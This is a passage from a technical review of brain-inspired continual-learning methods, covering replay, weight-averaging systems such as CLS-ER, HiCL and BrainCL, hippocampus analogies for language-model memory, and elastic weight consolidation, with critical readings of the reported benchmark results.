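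Here x is a new image with label y, x′ is a generated image, S(x; θ) is the answer of the classifier with weights θ, and ℓ measures the error. The fraction r sets how much the new task counts. For the fifth of five equally important tasks, r would be 0.2. The second term uses the old classifier's answer as its target instead of a true label, so any mistakes the old classifier makes pass to the new one.

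On handwritten digits learned two at a time, this method came close to replaying real images. In another test, Shin and colleagues trained five classifiers in sequence. Each one after the first learned only from images and labels generated by its predecessor, and accuracy fell only from 98.8% to 98.6%. Replaying random noise in place of images did not prevent the forgetting of old tasks, so the generated images have to resemble the originals. The method lost some accuracy on photographs of house numbers, which are harder to generate.

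FearNet combines a small store of examples with a network that can generate them. The store, called the "hippocampus", keeps the examples of recent classes and classifies a new input by its distance from the nearest of them. The generator, called the "medial prefrontal cortex", both classifies inputs and reconstructs them. After every ten new classes, the system enters a "sleep" phase in which the cortical network generates examples of old classes and trains on them together with the contents of the hippocampus. The system then empties the hippocampus. A third network, named after the basolateral amygdala, selects which of the two memories to use for each input.

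On CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, FearNet's accuracy over the training sequence averaged 94.7% of that of a network trained on all the classes together. iCaRL, which stores 20 real examples per class, averaged 74.9%. But every system in this comparison learned half of the classes together at the start and received features from a large network already trained on photographs, so FearNet did not have to learn to extract visual features while avoiding forgetting.

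*Semi-parametric Memory Consolidation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that generators have difficulty producing high-resolution images and forget when they learn new tasks. *Label-Efficient Online Continual Object Detection in Streaming Video* (2022) reports that generative methods often fail on complex tasks such as finding objects in a scene.

For replay, a network can generate something simpler than an image. *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes an early step toward this called replay through feedback, in which a single network both classifies inputs and generates them through feedback connections. In *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* (2020), van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias extended this idea by having the network regenerate its own internal activity instead of pixels. Their method achieved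 the best results of its time on class-incremental CIFAR-100 without storing data. Other models both keep separate records and learn to reconstruct them. Jun and colleagues do this with an autoencoder and a Hopfield network, which is a type of associative memory.

### A fast and a slow set of weights

A buffer or generator gives the classifier old material, but the classifier still learns at one speed. *DualNet* (Pham, Liu and Hoi, 2021) divides it into two networks. The slow network learns general visual features from buffered images without using their labels. It is trained to produce matching codes for two distorted versions of the same image. The fast network, which is small, takes each image as input and strengthens or weakens the slow network's features to suit that image.

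The slow network in DualNet takes several trial steps and then moves its weights only a fraction β of the way to where they led:

φ ← φ + β × (φ_trial − φ)

This has the same form as the running average in the 1995 argument for slow learning. But errors on labelled images also change the slow network's weights as the images arrive, so the two learners differ more in what they learn from than in how fast they learn. Pham and colleagues report that DualNet beat the best existing methods by a large margin on two image benchmarks. *Label-Efficient Online Continual Object Detection in Streaming Video* criticises how much computing it needs, because the slow network takes many extra training steps on large batches.

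Arani and colleagues' system, CLS-ER, applies the running average directly. A working network learns from new images and a buffer, and two further copies follow it. From time to time, the program updates each copy by

θ_copy ← α × θ_copy + (1 − α) × θ_working

The "stable" and "plastic" copies are not trained on images directly. The stable copy's α is at least as high as the plastic copy's, and it updates less often, so it reflects a longer stretch of training. For example, if α were 0.999 and updates happened at one step in ten, the influence of any one state of the working network would take about 7,000 steps to halve.

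The copies influence the working network through an extra term in its loss:

L = (error on new and buffered images) + λ × (difference from a copy's outputs on buffered images)²

For each buffered image, the program uses whichever copy gives the correct class a higher probability. This helps limit how quickly the working network changes its classification of old images. At test time, the stable copy classifies the images.

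On Split CIFAR-10 with a buffer of 500 images, the working network was much more accurate on the last pair of classes (97.8%) than on the first (51.1%), while the stable copy was about equally accurate on both (78.6% and 77.5%). Averaged over all five pairs, the stable copy scored 74.4%, the working network 63.9%, and plain replay with the same buffer size 57.7%. Most of CLS-ER's advantage over plain replay in this test therefore seems to come from answering with averaged weights, and less from the copies' influence on training.

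The table shows class-incremental accuracy by number of buffered images, from Arani and colleagues' comparison. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of somewhat larger photographs. DER++ is plain replay that also stores the network's past outputs along with the images and trains the network to keep reproducing those outputs.

| Method | CIFAR-10: 200 | 500 | 5,120 | Tiny-ImageNet: 200 | 500 | 5,120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
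| Plain replay | 44.8% | 57.7% | 82.5% | 8.5% | 10.0% | 27.4% |
| DER++ | 64.9% | 72.7% | 85.2% | 11.0% | 19.4% | 39.0% |
| CLS-ER | 66.2% | 75.2% | 86.8% | 23.5% | 31.0% | 46.7% |

CLS-ER beats plain replay throughout the table, but on CIFAR-10, DER++ achieves most of that improvement without a second network. CLS-ER's slow copies add much more on Tiny-ImageNet. On two easier tests with altered handwritten digits, DER++ did slightly better than CLS-ER when the buffer was large.

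### The cost of the slow copies

These comparisons give every method the same number of stored images, but CLS-ER also stores two extra networks. *Look-Ahead Selective Plasticity for Continual Learning of Visual Tasks* (2023) excludes CLS-ER from its main comparison because it estimates that a copy of ResNet-18, the network it uses, takes as much memory as more than 10,000 training examples. The estimate is reasonable, since ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, which take up 45 megabytes, and a CIFAR-10 image takes up 3 kilobytes.

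By that measure, CLS-ER with 500 images uses as much memory as plain replay with more than 20,000. Plain replay scored 82.5% on CIFAR-10 with only 5,120 images, well above CLS-ER's 75.2%. A developer who is free to store images would do better to use the memory for them.

The case is less clear for Tiny-ImageNet, where each image is four times as large and the two copies take as much space as about 7,300 images. Plain replay scored 27.4% with 5,120 images, about two-thirds of an equal memory budget, while CLS-ER scored 31.0% with 500. The copies may be worth the memory they use there, but the table isn't enough to tell. They are also useful when a developer is allowed to keep weights but not people's photographs.

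Averaging weights also works without a theory of the brain. Arani and colleagues adapted their update from Mean Teacher, a 2017 method for learning from partly labelled data. Soutif-Cormerais, Carta and Van de Weijer (2023) arrived at the same kind of average after noticing that combining models from different stages of training improved continual learning. They found that using averaged weights only at test time could drastically improve several existing methods. *Memory Is Not the Bottleneck* (2025) also averages weights, and resets inactive ones to their earlier values. It justifies averaging on the grounds that this leads to flatter regions of the error surface, where changing the weights increases the error less.

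It is also unclear whether a system needs copies at two speeds. Arani and colleagues described a simpler version of CLS-ER with one slow copy, called Mean-ER, and report that two copies work better. *TriRE* (2023) kept a single copy but added protection for important weights and separate parts of the network for different tasks. It outperformed Mean-ER on all three datasets tested. Because this comparison was with the single-copy version, it leaves open whether a second copy would be as useful as the other additions.

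### HiCL: a hippocampal circuit for each task

CLS-ER copies the brain's division between fast and slow learning but not its anatomy. *HiCL* copies the anatomy too, at least in outline. It has one module, or expert, for each task, and each expert's stages follow the path signals take through the hippocampus.

A small network shared by all the experts first turns an image into features, f. The next layer computes sin(Wf + φ) with four sets of learned weights W and offsets φ. It is named after grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced positions as an animal moves. A "dentate gyrus" layer of 1,024 units then keeps its most active 5% and sets the rest to zero. The "CA3" stage is a two-layer network that transforms this sparse code in a single pass. It lacks the connections among cells that let real CA3 complete a pattern. The "CA1" stage combines the sparse code with CA3's output and passes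 the result to the classifier.

To choose an expert at test time, the program compares codes. Each expert keeps a prototype u, a running average of the dentate codes p that it produced while learning its task:

u ← 0.99 × u + 0.01 × p

Each expert's dentate layer turns a new image into a code, and HiCL measures the angle between that code and the expert's prototype. It then uses the expert with the best match or blends the answers of several. HiCL therefore needs task labels during training but not at test time.

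Training has two phases. In the first, an expert learns to classify the images in its own task. Replay, comparison with frozen earlier copies, and elastic weight consolidation (a penalty for changing weights that earlier tasks relied on) protect old knowledge during this phase. In the second, the program trains only the dentate layers, so that an image's code matches the right expert's prototype and not the others.

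*HiCL* tests its system on Split CIFAR-10 and on Tiny-ImageNet divided into ten tasks of 20 classes. With 200 buffered images per task, the larger version scored 60.5% on class-incremental CIFAR-10, above plain replay (47.8%) and DER++ (56.7%) but below E2Net (67.2%), the strongest rival. With 500 per task, it scored 65.6%, behind DER++ at 66.5% and E2Net at 72.2%. On Tiny-ImageNet it led with both buffer sizes, scoring 25.5% and 25.7% to E2Net's 15.4% and 22.5%. When the test identified which task each image belonged to, HiCL scored about 92% on CIFAR-10 and 63% on Tiny-ImageNet.

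Rival methods look weaker in *HiCL* than elsewhere. It reports 8.8% for DER++ on Tiny-ImageNet with the 500 setting, less than half of the 19.4% in Arani, Sarfraz and Zonooz's table. *HiCL* also leaves CLS-ER out of its comparison. *CLS ER*, the page that accompanies Arani, Sarfraz and Zonooz's code, lists higher scores for that method than HiCL's on CIFAR-10, both with and without the task label. On class-incremental Tiny-ImageNet, CLS-ER scored 31.0% with 500 images in total, while HiCL scored 25.7% with 500 per task, or 5,000 in all.

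HiCL's main advantage is that it needs less computation. The larger version uses 84 million arithmetic operations to process a CIFAR-10 image, against 236 million for plain replay. But HiCL starts from a small LeNet-type network, while the baselines use a ResNet, so some of the saving would come from the smaller network whatever was built on top of it. *HiCL* also reports 16 million operations for the small version when only one expert runs. This figure includes the shared network and one expert, though every expert's dentate layer has to process the image before the program can choose which expert to run.

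Storing more images hardly helps HiCL. On class-incremental CIFAR-10, it scored 67.2% with 1,000 images per task and 63.7% with 5,000 per task, which is half the training set. Plain replay in Arani and colleagues' table reached 82.5% with 5,120 images in total, although it used a larger network. HiCL appears to be limited by how well it chooses an expert. With 200 to 500 images per task, it chose the right one for 63–68% of images. With the right expert, it classified about 92% of images correctly, and 0.92 × 0.68 is 0.63, close to the class-incremental score. Yet *HiCL* describes problems with this routing as rare, affecting less than 5% of samples.

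Its ablations show the accuracy of the system on CIFAR-10 after removing one component at a time.

| Version | Task given | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 92.7% | 58.0% |
| Without "CA3" | 92.3% | 58.7% |
| Without elastic weight consolidation | 89.5% | 58.9% |
| Without running averages for prototypes | 90.6% | 56.3% |
| Without "CA1" | 92.6% | 52.4% |
| Without sparsity in the "dentate gyrus" | 55.9% | 30.7% |
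| Without the second training phase's objective | 91.6% | 19.2% |
| Without routing by dentate codes | 91.8% | 18.4% |

Removing CA3 made no real difference, so pattern completion, the function associated with the brain region it is named after, does not explain why HiCL works on this benchmark. CA1 contributes a few points. Routing matters most. Without it, the system does about as well as a network with no protection against forgetting, even though the experts can still perform their tasks.

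The large drop is less impressive than it looks, because separate experts are useless in the class-incremental setting without some way to choose among them. *HiCL* doesn't compare its routing with an ordinary learned router, or with prototypes made from ordinary features, as it would need to do to credit the dentate gyrus. The result without sparsity is also odd. At 55.9%, it is barely better than guessing between two classes, and worse than the unprotected network's 66.1%. The other components seem to depend so heavily on sparse codes that removing the sparsity breaks the system, but this doesn't show that sparse codes would beat dense ones in a system designed for dense codes.

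*HiCL* doesn't include two important ablations, one without the grid-cell layer and one without replay, the component with the best independent evidence behind it.

### Sleeping on compressed images

Liu and colleagues based their system, BrainCL, on a different part of the theory. They argue that the brain is unlikely to store pixels and that a generator shared by all tasks will forget, so BrainCL stores a compact "memory cue" for each image and, for each task, a separate network that turns cues back into images.

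A "pattern separation" network of four layers shrinks an image by a factor of 16 in each direction and produces 192 numbers for each remaining position. The program rounds these numbers and encodes them as a short string of bits. A four-layer "pattern completion" network learns to restore the image. Training reduces the sum

(pixel error of the restored image) + 0.01 × (estimated number of bits in the cue)

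Once all the images of a task have cues, the program discards the separation network and keeps the cues and the completion network.

Learning then alternates between two phases. In the wake phase, the system restores images of the new task from their cues and trains only the final classifying layer on them. In the sleep phase, which uses no new input, it moves the most typical examples of each class into long-term memory, clears the working memory and trains the whole network on restored images from all tasks so far.

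Liu and colleagues describe the main test as class-incremental learning on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset, with ten classes learned at a time. They also tested on Core50, which has 50 household objects filmed for robot vision, and on 40 medical image classes from MedMNIST. The table gives accuracy on all classes after the last task and the extra memory, in megabytes, that each method needed. DER here is a method that adds a new network for each task and is unrelated to DER++.

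| Method | ImageNet-100 | Core50 | MedMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 9.2% | 9.7% | 9.0% |
| Plain replay | 39.6% (287 MB) | 47.8% (72 MB) | 54.7% (115 MB) |
| iCaRL | 48.2% (287 MB) | 53.3% (72 MB) | 60.3% (115 MB) |
| DER | 63.5% (672 MB) | 60.1% (457 MB) | 66.7% (500 MB) |
| BrainCL | 74.2% (280 MB) | 78.4% (70 MB) | 76.2% (97 MB) |
| All classes together | 82.9% | 86.8% | 81.8% |

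These gains are large, and the photographs are far more detailed than those in most of the earlier tests. BrainCL also beat the baselines on corrupted images, on classes with very unequal numbers of examples, and at detecting inputs from classes it had never learned. It remained 9 points below joint training on ImageNet-100, so Liu and colleagues' phrase "nearly optimal" is generous.

Liu and colleagues report no ablations, such as removing the wake phase or selecting memories another way, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from imitating the brain. The memory figures suggest a simpler explanation, which is that BrainCL stored more images than the baselines. An uncompressed photograph of 224 by 224 pixels takes up about 150 kilobytes, and 2,000 of them take up 287 megabytes, exactly the amount listed for plain replay. The baselines therefore stored raw pixels, while BrainCL stored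 compressed images. It kept ten times as many per class on Core50 (100 against 10) and up to 50 times as many on MedMNIST (up to 1,000 against 20).

The MedMNIST test had at most 1,000 training images in any class, so BrainCL could keep all of them. This was close to training on the full data set in compressed form, so BrainCL's success mainly shows that the compression preserved the information needed for classification. On Core50, the baselines also used up memory on enlarged images. Plain replay could have stored three times as many images in the same space at their original size of 128 by 128 pixels.

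The memory module resembles a learned image compressor more than the dentate gyrus. Its training objective rewards short codes and accurate restoration, but has no term for keeping the codes of similar images apart. A fairer test would let plain replay store images in an ordinary compressed format such as JPEG, with the same number of megabytes and the same training schedule as BrainCL. In the paper, BrainCL's whole network starts with a learning rate of 0.1, while the baselines start with 0.001. If BrainCL still performed much better under matched conditions, more of its advantage could be attributed to the wake and sleep phases.

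### What accuracy can test about a named part

Accuracy tables are more useful for ruling out claims about a part of a model than for establishing them. HiCL is as accurate without its CA3 stage as with it, so the recovery of complete memories in CA3 can't explain its accuracy. The result doesn't show what the CA3 stage encodes, which might include useful information that another route through the model also supplies.

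Accuracy can also measure how well a part does its job if the job is simple and has a known right answer. Kemker and Kanan named FearNet's third network after the amygdala because experiments in mice suggested that this region changes where it retrieves a fear memory from as the memory ages. The network chooses which of FearNet's two memory stores to use. When Kemker and Kanan replaced it with an oracle that always chose the right store, accuracy relative to joint training rose from 94.7% to 100.2%, and accuracy on the newest classes rose from 82.4% to 91.2%. Choosing the wrong store therefore caused most of FearNet's shortfall relative to joint training.

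That is a correct, testable statement about what a part does, and it meets part of the definition of interpretability. But it is true because the engineers built a switch with two settings. They could have called the switch a router and run the same test. Knowing about fear in mice would not help anyone predict which images it gets wrong.

*HiCL* goes further and describes what its experts encode. It suggests that an expert for cats and dogs responds to fur, whiskers and ear shape, while one for aeroplanes and ships responds to wings and water. Its evidence is a set of plots in which the codes for different tasks form separate clusters. But the second training phase explicitly pushes the codes apart, so the clusters show that training worked as intended, not that any unit responds to whiskers. Testing that would require changing only the whiskers in a picture and measuring how the units respond.

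Quite different methods can get similar scores. CLS-ER and DER++ score within three points of each other on Split CIFAR-10 at every buffer size, although CLS-ER makes predictions with a slowly changing average of its past weights and DER++ has no slow network.

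## Language models with a fast and a slow memory

Engineers had to add a second memory to image classifiers, but a language model seems to have two from the start. Its weights change slowly as it trains on an enormous amount of text, and then stay fixed. Its context window, the stretch of text it can read at one time, takes in new information immediately. If a user mentions that her sister is called Ines, the model can use the name in its next reply without changing its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

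Many researchers compare a language model's weights to the neocortex and its context window to the hippocampus. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) call the two designs "strikingly similar" in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*. They also compare fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, to the replay that trains the neocortex during sleep.

### What the comparison leaves out

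A deployed model normally gets no such training. When a conversation ends, its content is gone unless a program saved it, and the next conversation starts from the same weights. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares this to anterograde amnesia, the condition HM had after his operation. Such a patient is aware of the present moment and remembers the distant past, much as the model can use its current context and what it learned before its training ended.

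These two comparisons conflict. HM lost much of his hippocampus in an operation, but people with his condition can still hold the present in mind. If a model is like HM, its context window corresponds to this surviving short-term memory, and it lacks a hippocampus.

Some researchers use "hippocampus" for a memory store outside the model. For example, some programs save past conversations as text and look up relevant passages later, a technique called retrieval. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (Suri and Manocha, 2026) describes these programs as having "a sophisticated hippocampus and no neocortex". Similarly, in Leibo and colleagues' model of human decisions, the hippocampus corresponds to a store of saved memories. "Hippocampus" can therefore mean either the model's input text or a database outside the model, and findings about one may not apply to the other.

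### Attention and recall

McClelland himself made a more exact comparison in the abstract of *Complementary Learning Systems in Brains and Machines*, a 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR. He wrote that today's AI systems have complementary learning systems "in a sense", and he used the modern Hopfield network to connect the brain with the transformer.

A Hopfield network performs pattern completion. The modern version compares a partial or noisy cue ξ with every stored pattern xᵢ and returns a weighted blend:

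output = Σ pᵢ xᵢ, where pᵢ = exp(β xᵢ · ξ) / Σⱼ exp(β xⱼ · ξ)

The number β sets how strongly the best match dominates. Suppose three stored patterns have products with the cue of 4, 1 and 0. At β = 1, the best match makes up 94% of the blend. At β = 2, it makes up 99.7%, so the network completes the pattern almost perfectly.

Attention, the operation by which a transformer draws on earlier text, has the same form. The model computes a key k and a value v for each earlier token, and a query q for the current one. Its output is

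output = Σ pₜ vₜ, where pₜ = exp(q · kₜ / √N) / Σₛ exp(q · kₛ / √N)

and N is the length of a key. The query acts as the cue, the keys as the stored patterns, and β equals 1/√N. As *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) explains, Ramsauer and colleagues proved that one update of the Hopfield network, with its output passed through a further set of weights, is exactly one attention layer.

The equivalence covers a single retrieval step. A Hopfield network can feed its output back in as a new cue and settle on one memory over several cycles. Attention can't repeat the step this way because it returns a value, which is a different kind of thing from a key. The proof also relates attention to a mathematical model of memory, not to measurements from a hippocampus. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* therefore rates the link to biological memory as a "functional analogy" and finds no biological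 basis for how such a layer learns in an ordinary trained network.

Transformers and brains differ most in how they store past states. Bhandarkar and McClelland (2025), in *Neural Computation Without Slots*, point out that a transformer keeps the keys and values of thousands or even millions of past tokens, each in its own slot of computer memory. A brain can keep only four or five unrelated items active at a time, so it probably stores past states in its connections. The paper shows that a network could do what attention does by holding each key in a neuron's incoming connections and the matching value in its outgoing ones.

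Bhandarkar and McClelland also tested how well memories stored in connections survive as new ones are added. One network stored each memory in a single neuron, erasing whatever that neuron had held. The other spread each memory over 50 of its 2,000 neurons and moved their weights only 30% of the way towards the new pattern. The two networks had the same number of connections, and each saw 4,000 random patterns once. The single-neuron network was slightly better at recalling the newest patterns, but the distributed one retained more of those that were at least 16 patterns old. When the patterns were similar, with an average overlap of about 49%, the distributed network lost this advantage and did worse, as the 1995 account of interference would predict. Bhandarkar and McClelland suggest adding a stage that separates similar patterns before storing them.

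Some language models replace attention with "fast weights", a fixed-size set of connections that the model rewrites as it reads. According to *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025), these models are competitive on average, but standard transformers beat them by a large margin on tasks that require precise retrieval. Engineers therefore combine attention and fast-weight layers in one model, which the paper compares to complementary learning systems. The two memories in this comparison are those of the attention and fast-weight layers, both inside the network and separate from its slowly trained weights.

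### Sleeping and dreaming

Behrouz and colleagues add the transfer that the amnesia comparison says is missing. Their model has an attention layer followed by a chain of blocks, each of which updates its weights less often than the one before. An update to a fast block can erase what it held, so the model first "sleeps" and passes that knowledge to the next, slower block:

1. The program calculates the fast block's new weights but doesn't apply them yet.
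2. It adds a small set of new weights to the slower block.
3. It trains only these added weights, until the model with the updated fast block behaves like the model before the update. The two versions of the model generate the training text themselves.
4. It applies the update and clears any extra weights that earlier sleeps had added to the fast block.

The model then "dreams". It reads a passage and writes practice material about it. The program trains a temporary copy of the model on each piece and rewards the model for material that improves the copy's performance.

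In one test, the model had to answer questions about a passage it could no longer see. The original model got 31.9% right, and simple fine-tuning on the passage raised this to 33.4%. SEAL, an earlier method in which a model writes its own training material, reached 46.7%, and the full Sleep system 48.9%. Without dreaming, which Behrouz and colleagues adapted from SEAL, Sleep scored only 35.7%. Dreaming therefore accounts for about 13 of the 17 points Sleep gained over the original model. The pattern was the same with 200 passages to learn, where Sleep scored 46.2%, SEAL 43.2% and Sleep without dreaming 36.2%.

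Those scores measure how well the model learns new facts. A test with two languages comes closer to measuring forgetting. The models learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang, which were not in their training data, from material in their context. When they had to learn one language after the other, a model that relied on context alone returned almost to its initial performance. A model with three stages of consolidation did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. Ordinary fine-tuning led to catastrophic forgetting of at least one language.

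That result supports transfer into slower weights, but it doesn't show how much adding new ones helps. Behrouz and colleagues removed the added weights only in tests of competition mathematics, where scores fell by about one point. They report 80% success on abstract puzzles, against 72.5% for SEAL, but the test used only eight held-out puzzles, so it is weak evidence about which method is better.

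### Writing a conversation straight into weights

Sleep needs many rounds of training, whereas Suri and Manocha's system, CLAM, uses a second network to write a conversation into a low-rank adapter in a single pass. The language model's own weights stay frozen. The adapter changes a weight matrix W to W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 contains about 66,000.

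The second network reads the language model's internal activity during each session and folds it into a state of fixed size:

new state = (1 − g) × old state + g × new reading

This is the running average from the argument for slow learning, except that the network learns to set g for each part of the state, so it can preserve some parts and overwrite others. After the last session, the network turns the state into an adapter. CLAM also keeps the text of the sessions in a buffer and retrieves the best-matching passages for each question.

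Suri and Manocha trained the second network on synthetic conversations. A teacher model that could see the whole history answered questions, and the network had to produce adapters that let the language model give the same answers without seeing the history. They then tested CLAM on LoCoMo, a benchmark with 1,540 questions about long conversations, and used another language model to judge the answers.

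| Memory | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter only | 21.9% | 22.0% | 23.8% |
| Buffer only | 40.6% | 40.6% | 47.7% |
| Both | 47.7% | 51.6% | 55.3% |

The adapter helped most when retrieval failed, adding 12 to 15 points on the 36% of questions for which the buffer didn't return the relevant passage. When Suri and Manocha supplied the right passage every time, the adapter still added about 5 points on the two smaller models but nothing on Mistral-7B.

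The two memories also had different strengths, much as the theory would suggest. On questions about when something happened, the adapter alone scored 5–10% and the buffer alone 20–27%. On open-domain questions, whose answers rarely appear word for word in the history, the adapter did better with all three models (33–38% against 26–32%).

There is less evidence that the adapter works by building up knowledge over time. In one ablation, Suri and Manocha discarded the state at every session, which should leave an adapter that reflects only the last session. It still scored 16.7%, 17.2% and 24.1%. Most of the adapter's score on this benchmark evidently doesn't depend on accumulation, and on Mistral-7B accumulation didn't help at all. Part of the benefit may come from learning how to answer such questions. Giving the model an adapter made from someone else's conversations would test that.

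CLAM's clearest advantage is speed. It built its memory of a conversation in about 10 seconds, while Mem0, the strongest retrieval system in the comparison, took 200. On a second benchmark with longer histories, the adapter added 2 to 6 points to the buffer's score, but on two of the three models the gain was too small to rule out chance.

### Summaries against training

Coding assistants commonly deal with a full context window by summarising it and carrying on, which is called compaction. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) measured how much information survives repeated compaction.

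They had Claude Sonnet 4 generate ten software-development conversations of 50,000 to 65,000 tokens and extract 1,146 test questions from them. In each compaction cycle, they cut the context to about a sixth of its length and added a new conversation of about 60,000 tokens on the same project. They then asked a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, about the original conversation. Accuracy dropped to 43.2% after one cycle and 36.8% after three.

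For the consolidation condition, Claude extracted facts from the original conversation and the three later ones, then wrote 20 short practice dialogues about each fact. This produced about 18,000 training examples per project. Dennis and colleagues trained a low-rank adapter for Qwen on them, and Qwen then answered the same questions with nothing in its context. Claude judged all the answers.

| Condition | User's preferences | Corrected mistakes | Project facts | All questions |
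|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 31.8% | 9.1% | 7.7% | 11.8% |
| Three rounds of compaction | 62.0% | 36.3% | 31.5% | 36.8% |
| Consolidation into weights | 94.3% | 74.6% | 78.2% | 80.4% |
| Original conversation in context | 91.1% | 93.0% | 89.3% | 90.1% |

This is good evidence that repeated summarising loses a lot, especially specific details, but much weaker evidence that weights are the best place to store those details. The consolidation pipeline had access to the full conversations and produced about 920 facts per project, while the compacted model had to work from a summary of a summary. A program could have saved those facts as text and searched them, but the results include no retrieval condition. Dennis and colleagues also chose how long to train by looking at accuracy on the test questions, but this probably made little difference because accuracy had levelled off by then.

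The experiment doesn't test continual learning either. Accuracy stayed at 80–82% as conversations accumulated, but each time Dennis and colleagues trained a new adapter on facts from every conversation so far. This is joint training, which avoids catastrophic forgetting in ordinary networks too. They also didn't measure whether the training damaged the model's general knowledge.

### How much these systems claim about the brain

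Dennis and colleagues treat complementary learning systems as "a useful analogy" but point out that it fails for procedural memory. People with amnesia tend to keep this kind of memory, whereas corrections to past mistakes, which Dennis and colleagues class as procedural, survived compaction poorly.

*EVAF* (Han, 2026) is more explicit about the limits. The system has a fast memory, made of adjustable vectors placed before the model's input, and a slow one, a low-rank adapter. It selects a sentence for consolidation only if the sentence is surprising to the model and an outside program judges it emotionally significant. This resembles the proposal that the hippocampus replays important events more often. However, Han says that EVAF is "not a cognitive model" and does not equate its two stores with the hippocampus and cortex. The experiments used artificial text and an external judge of emotion,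 so there was nothing to compare with brain recordings.

EVAF also shows that consolidated weights can fail to keep specific details. Han trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on facts about five invented people and then gave it prompts that contained none of those facts. Words associated with the invented people appeared at a rate of 54%, compared with 1% for the untrained model. But the rate varied so much over four runs (standard deviation 44 points) that the difference wasn't statistically significant. The words reflected themes that all five people shared, such as music and climbing. Details that identified one person, such as Alice's cello, never appeared, whereas a retrieval system produced such details at a rate of 13.5%.

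Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for separate memories mainly on engineering grounds. Constantly changing a model's weights takes a lot of computation and causes forgetting. A frozen model with an ever-longer context becomes slow, reasons less well as the text grows and can't adapt when its circumstances change fundamentally. They therefore propose a working memory for the current task, a long-term store that a program can search and edit, and a core model that consolidates from this store only occasionally. Their guidelines draw on computer hardware as well as the brain, since computers also combine small, fast memories with large, slow ones and need rules for what to move or discard. The paper doesn't test this design experimentally, but the design wouldn't fail if the neuroscience turned out to be wrong.

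### Reading and deleting a memory

Dorovatas and colleagues expect separate stores to make models easier to explain, because a model could show which memories its answer came from. CLAM's buffer is plain text, so anyone can open it, read what a user said and delete it. The adapter built from the same conversations doesn't allow this, because it doesn't store passages separately in its 2.4 to 4.7 million weights (the number depends on the model).

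Deleting a passage from the buffer therefore doesn't remove any trace it left in the adapter. To remove that trace, an engineer could rebuild the adapter from the remaining sessions if someone has kept them, which takes little compute in CLAM's case. Dennis and colleagues' method leaves a readable list of the facts used in training, so an engineer could delete one and retrain in about an hour and a half on a data-centre chip. But the list shows only what the model was meant to learn. The model still got about a fifth of the test questions wrong, and Dennis and colleagues did not check whether training had also changed its safety behaviour.

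People can delete some memories that they can't read. Dorovatas and colleagues rate deletion as easy for any store that gives each item its own slot, including stores that hold internal codes instead of text. For example, a saved set of keys and values can be erased cleanly, but a person would see only numbers in it.

The presence of a fact in a readable memory doesn't show that the model used it to answer. In one of Han's experiments, GPT-2 produced identifying details at a rate of 13.5% with retrieval but without its consolidated weights. With both, the rate was only 0.5%, even though the facts were in the prompt. Researchers can test whether a stored episode influenced an answer by deleting it and asking again. Separate slots make this ablation easy, but like any ablation, it doesn't reveal how the model used the episode.

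Separate slots are also the feature that Bhandarkar and McClelland consider least like the brain. In their network that stores each memory in a single neuron, a researcher could read a memory from that neuron's connections and erase it without changing other memories. In the more biologically realistic version, each memory is spread over 50 neurons that also hold parts of many other memories. Making the fast store more like a hippocampus would therefore make its contents harder to read.

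## Learners that protect connections or switch on only part of the network

Replay keeps old knowledge in a network by training on it again. Other brain-inspired methods are designed to prevent new learning from overwriting the old in the first place. Some make certain weights harder to change, and others use different parts of the network for different tasks.

Engineers can cite the same experiment in mice in support of both approaches. According to *Leveraging dendritic properties to advance machine learning and neuro-inspired computing*, Cichon and Gan (2015) found that learning different movement tasks strengthened connections on different dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives most of its signals. Engineers could infer from this that a brain protects the connections an old task relies on, or that it gives each task its own connections.

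### Making important weights harder to change

Kirkpatrick and colleagues took the first lesson in 2017, when they introduced elastic weight consolidation. After a network has learned task A, the program estimates how much each weight matters for A. While the network learns task B, the program minimises

(error on B) + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

where wᵢ* is the value of weight i at the end of task A, Fᵢ is its estimated importance, and λ sets the overall strength of the protection. To estimate Fᵢ, the program runs the trained network on examples from A, measures how sensitive the log-probability of the answer is to that weight, and averages the squared sensitivities.

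Suppose a network has two weights, both equal to 1 after task A, with importances of 9 and 0.25. The error on B is ½(w₁ − 3)² + ½(w₂ − 3)², so ordinary training moves both weights to 3. With the penalty and λ = 1, each weight settles at

wᵢ = (3 + Fᵢ) / (1 + Fᵢ)

The important weight stops at 1.2 and the unimportant one moves to 2.6. The estimated rise in the error on A is 0.5, compared with 18.5 after ordinary training. But the error on B falls only from 4 to 1.7, because B also depends on the weight that A uses. The penalty would have interfered with learning B much less if changing the unimportant weight alone had been enough to solve it.

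The penalty has the same form as ½ Δᵀ H Δ, the estimate of damage from a matrix of curvatures, but it keeps only one number per weight, so it misses interactions between weights. If task A depends only on the sum of two weights, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't affect performance on A, but the penalty still discourages it.

Elastic weight consolidation works reasonably well when one set of weights can serve all the tasks. McKee, Hazy and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex-Inspired Continual Learning*, tested it on ten tasks, each using handwritten digits with their pixels scrambled in a different fixed way. After the last task, a network with elastic weight consolidation averaged 94.1% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network with no protection.

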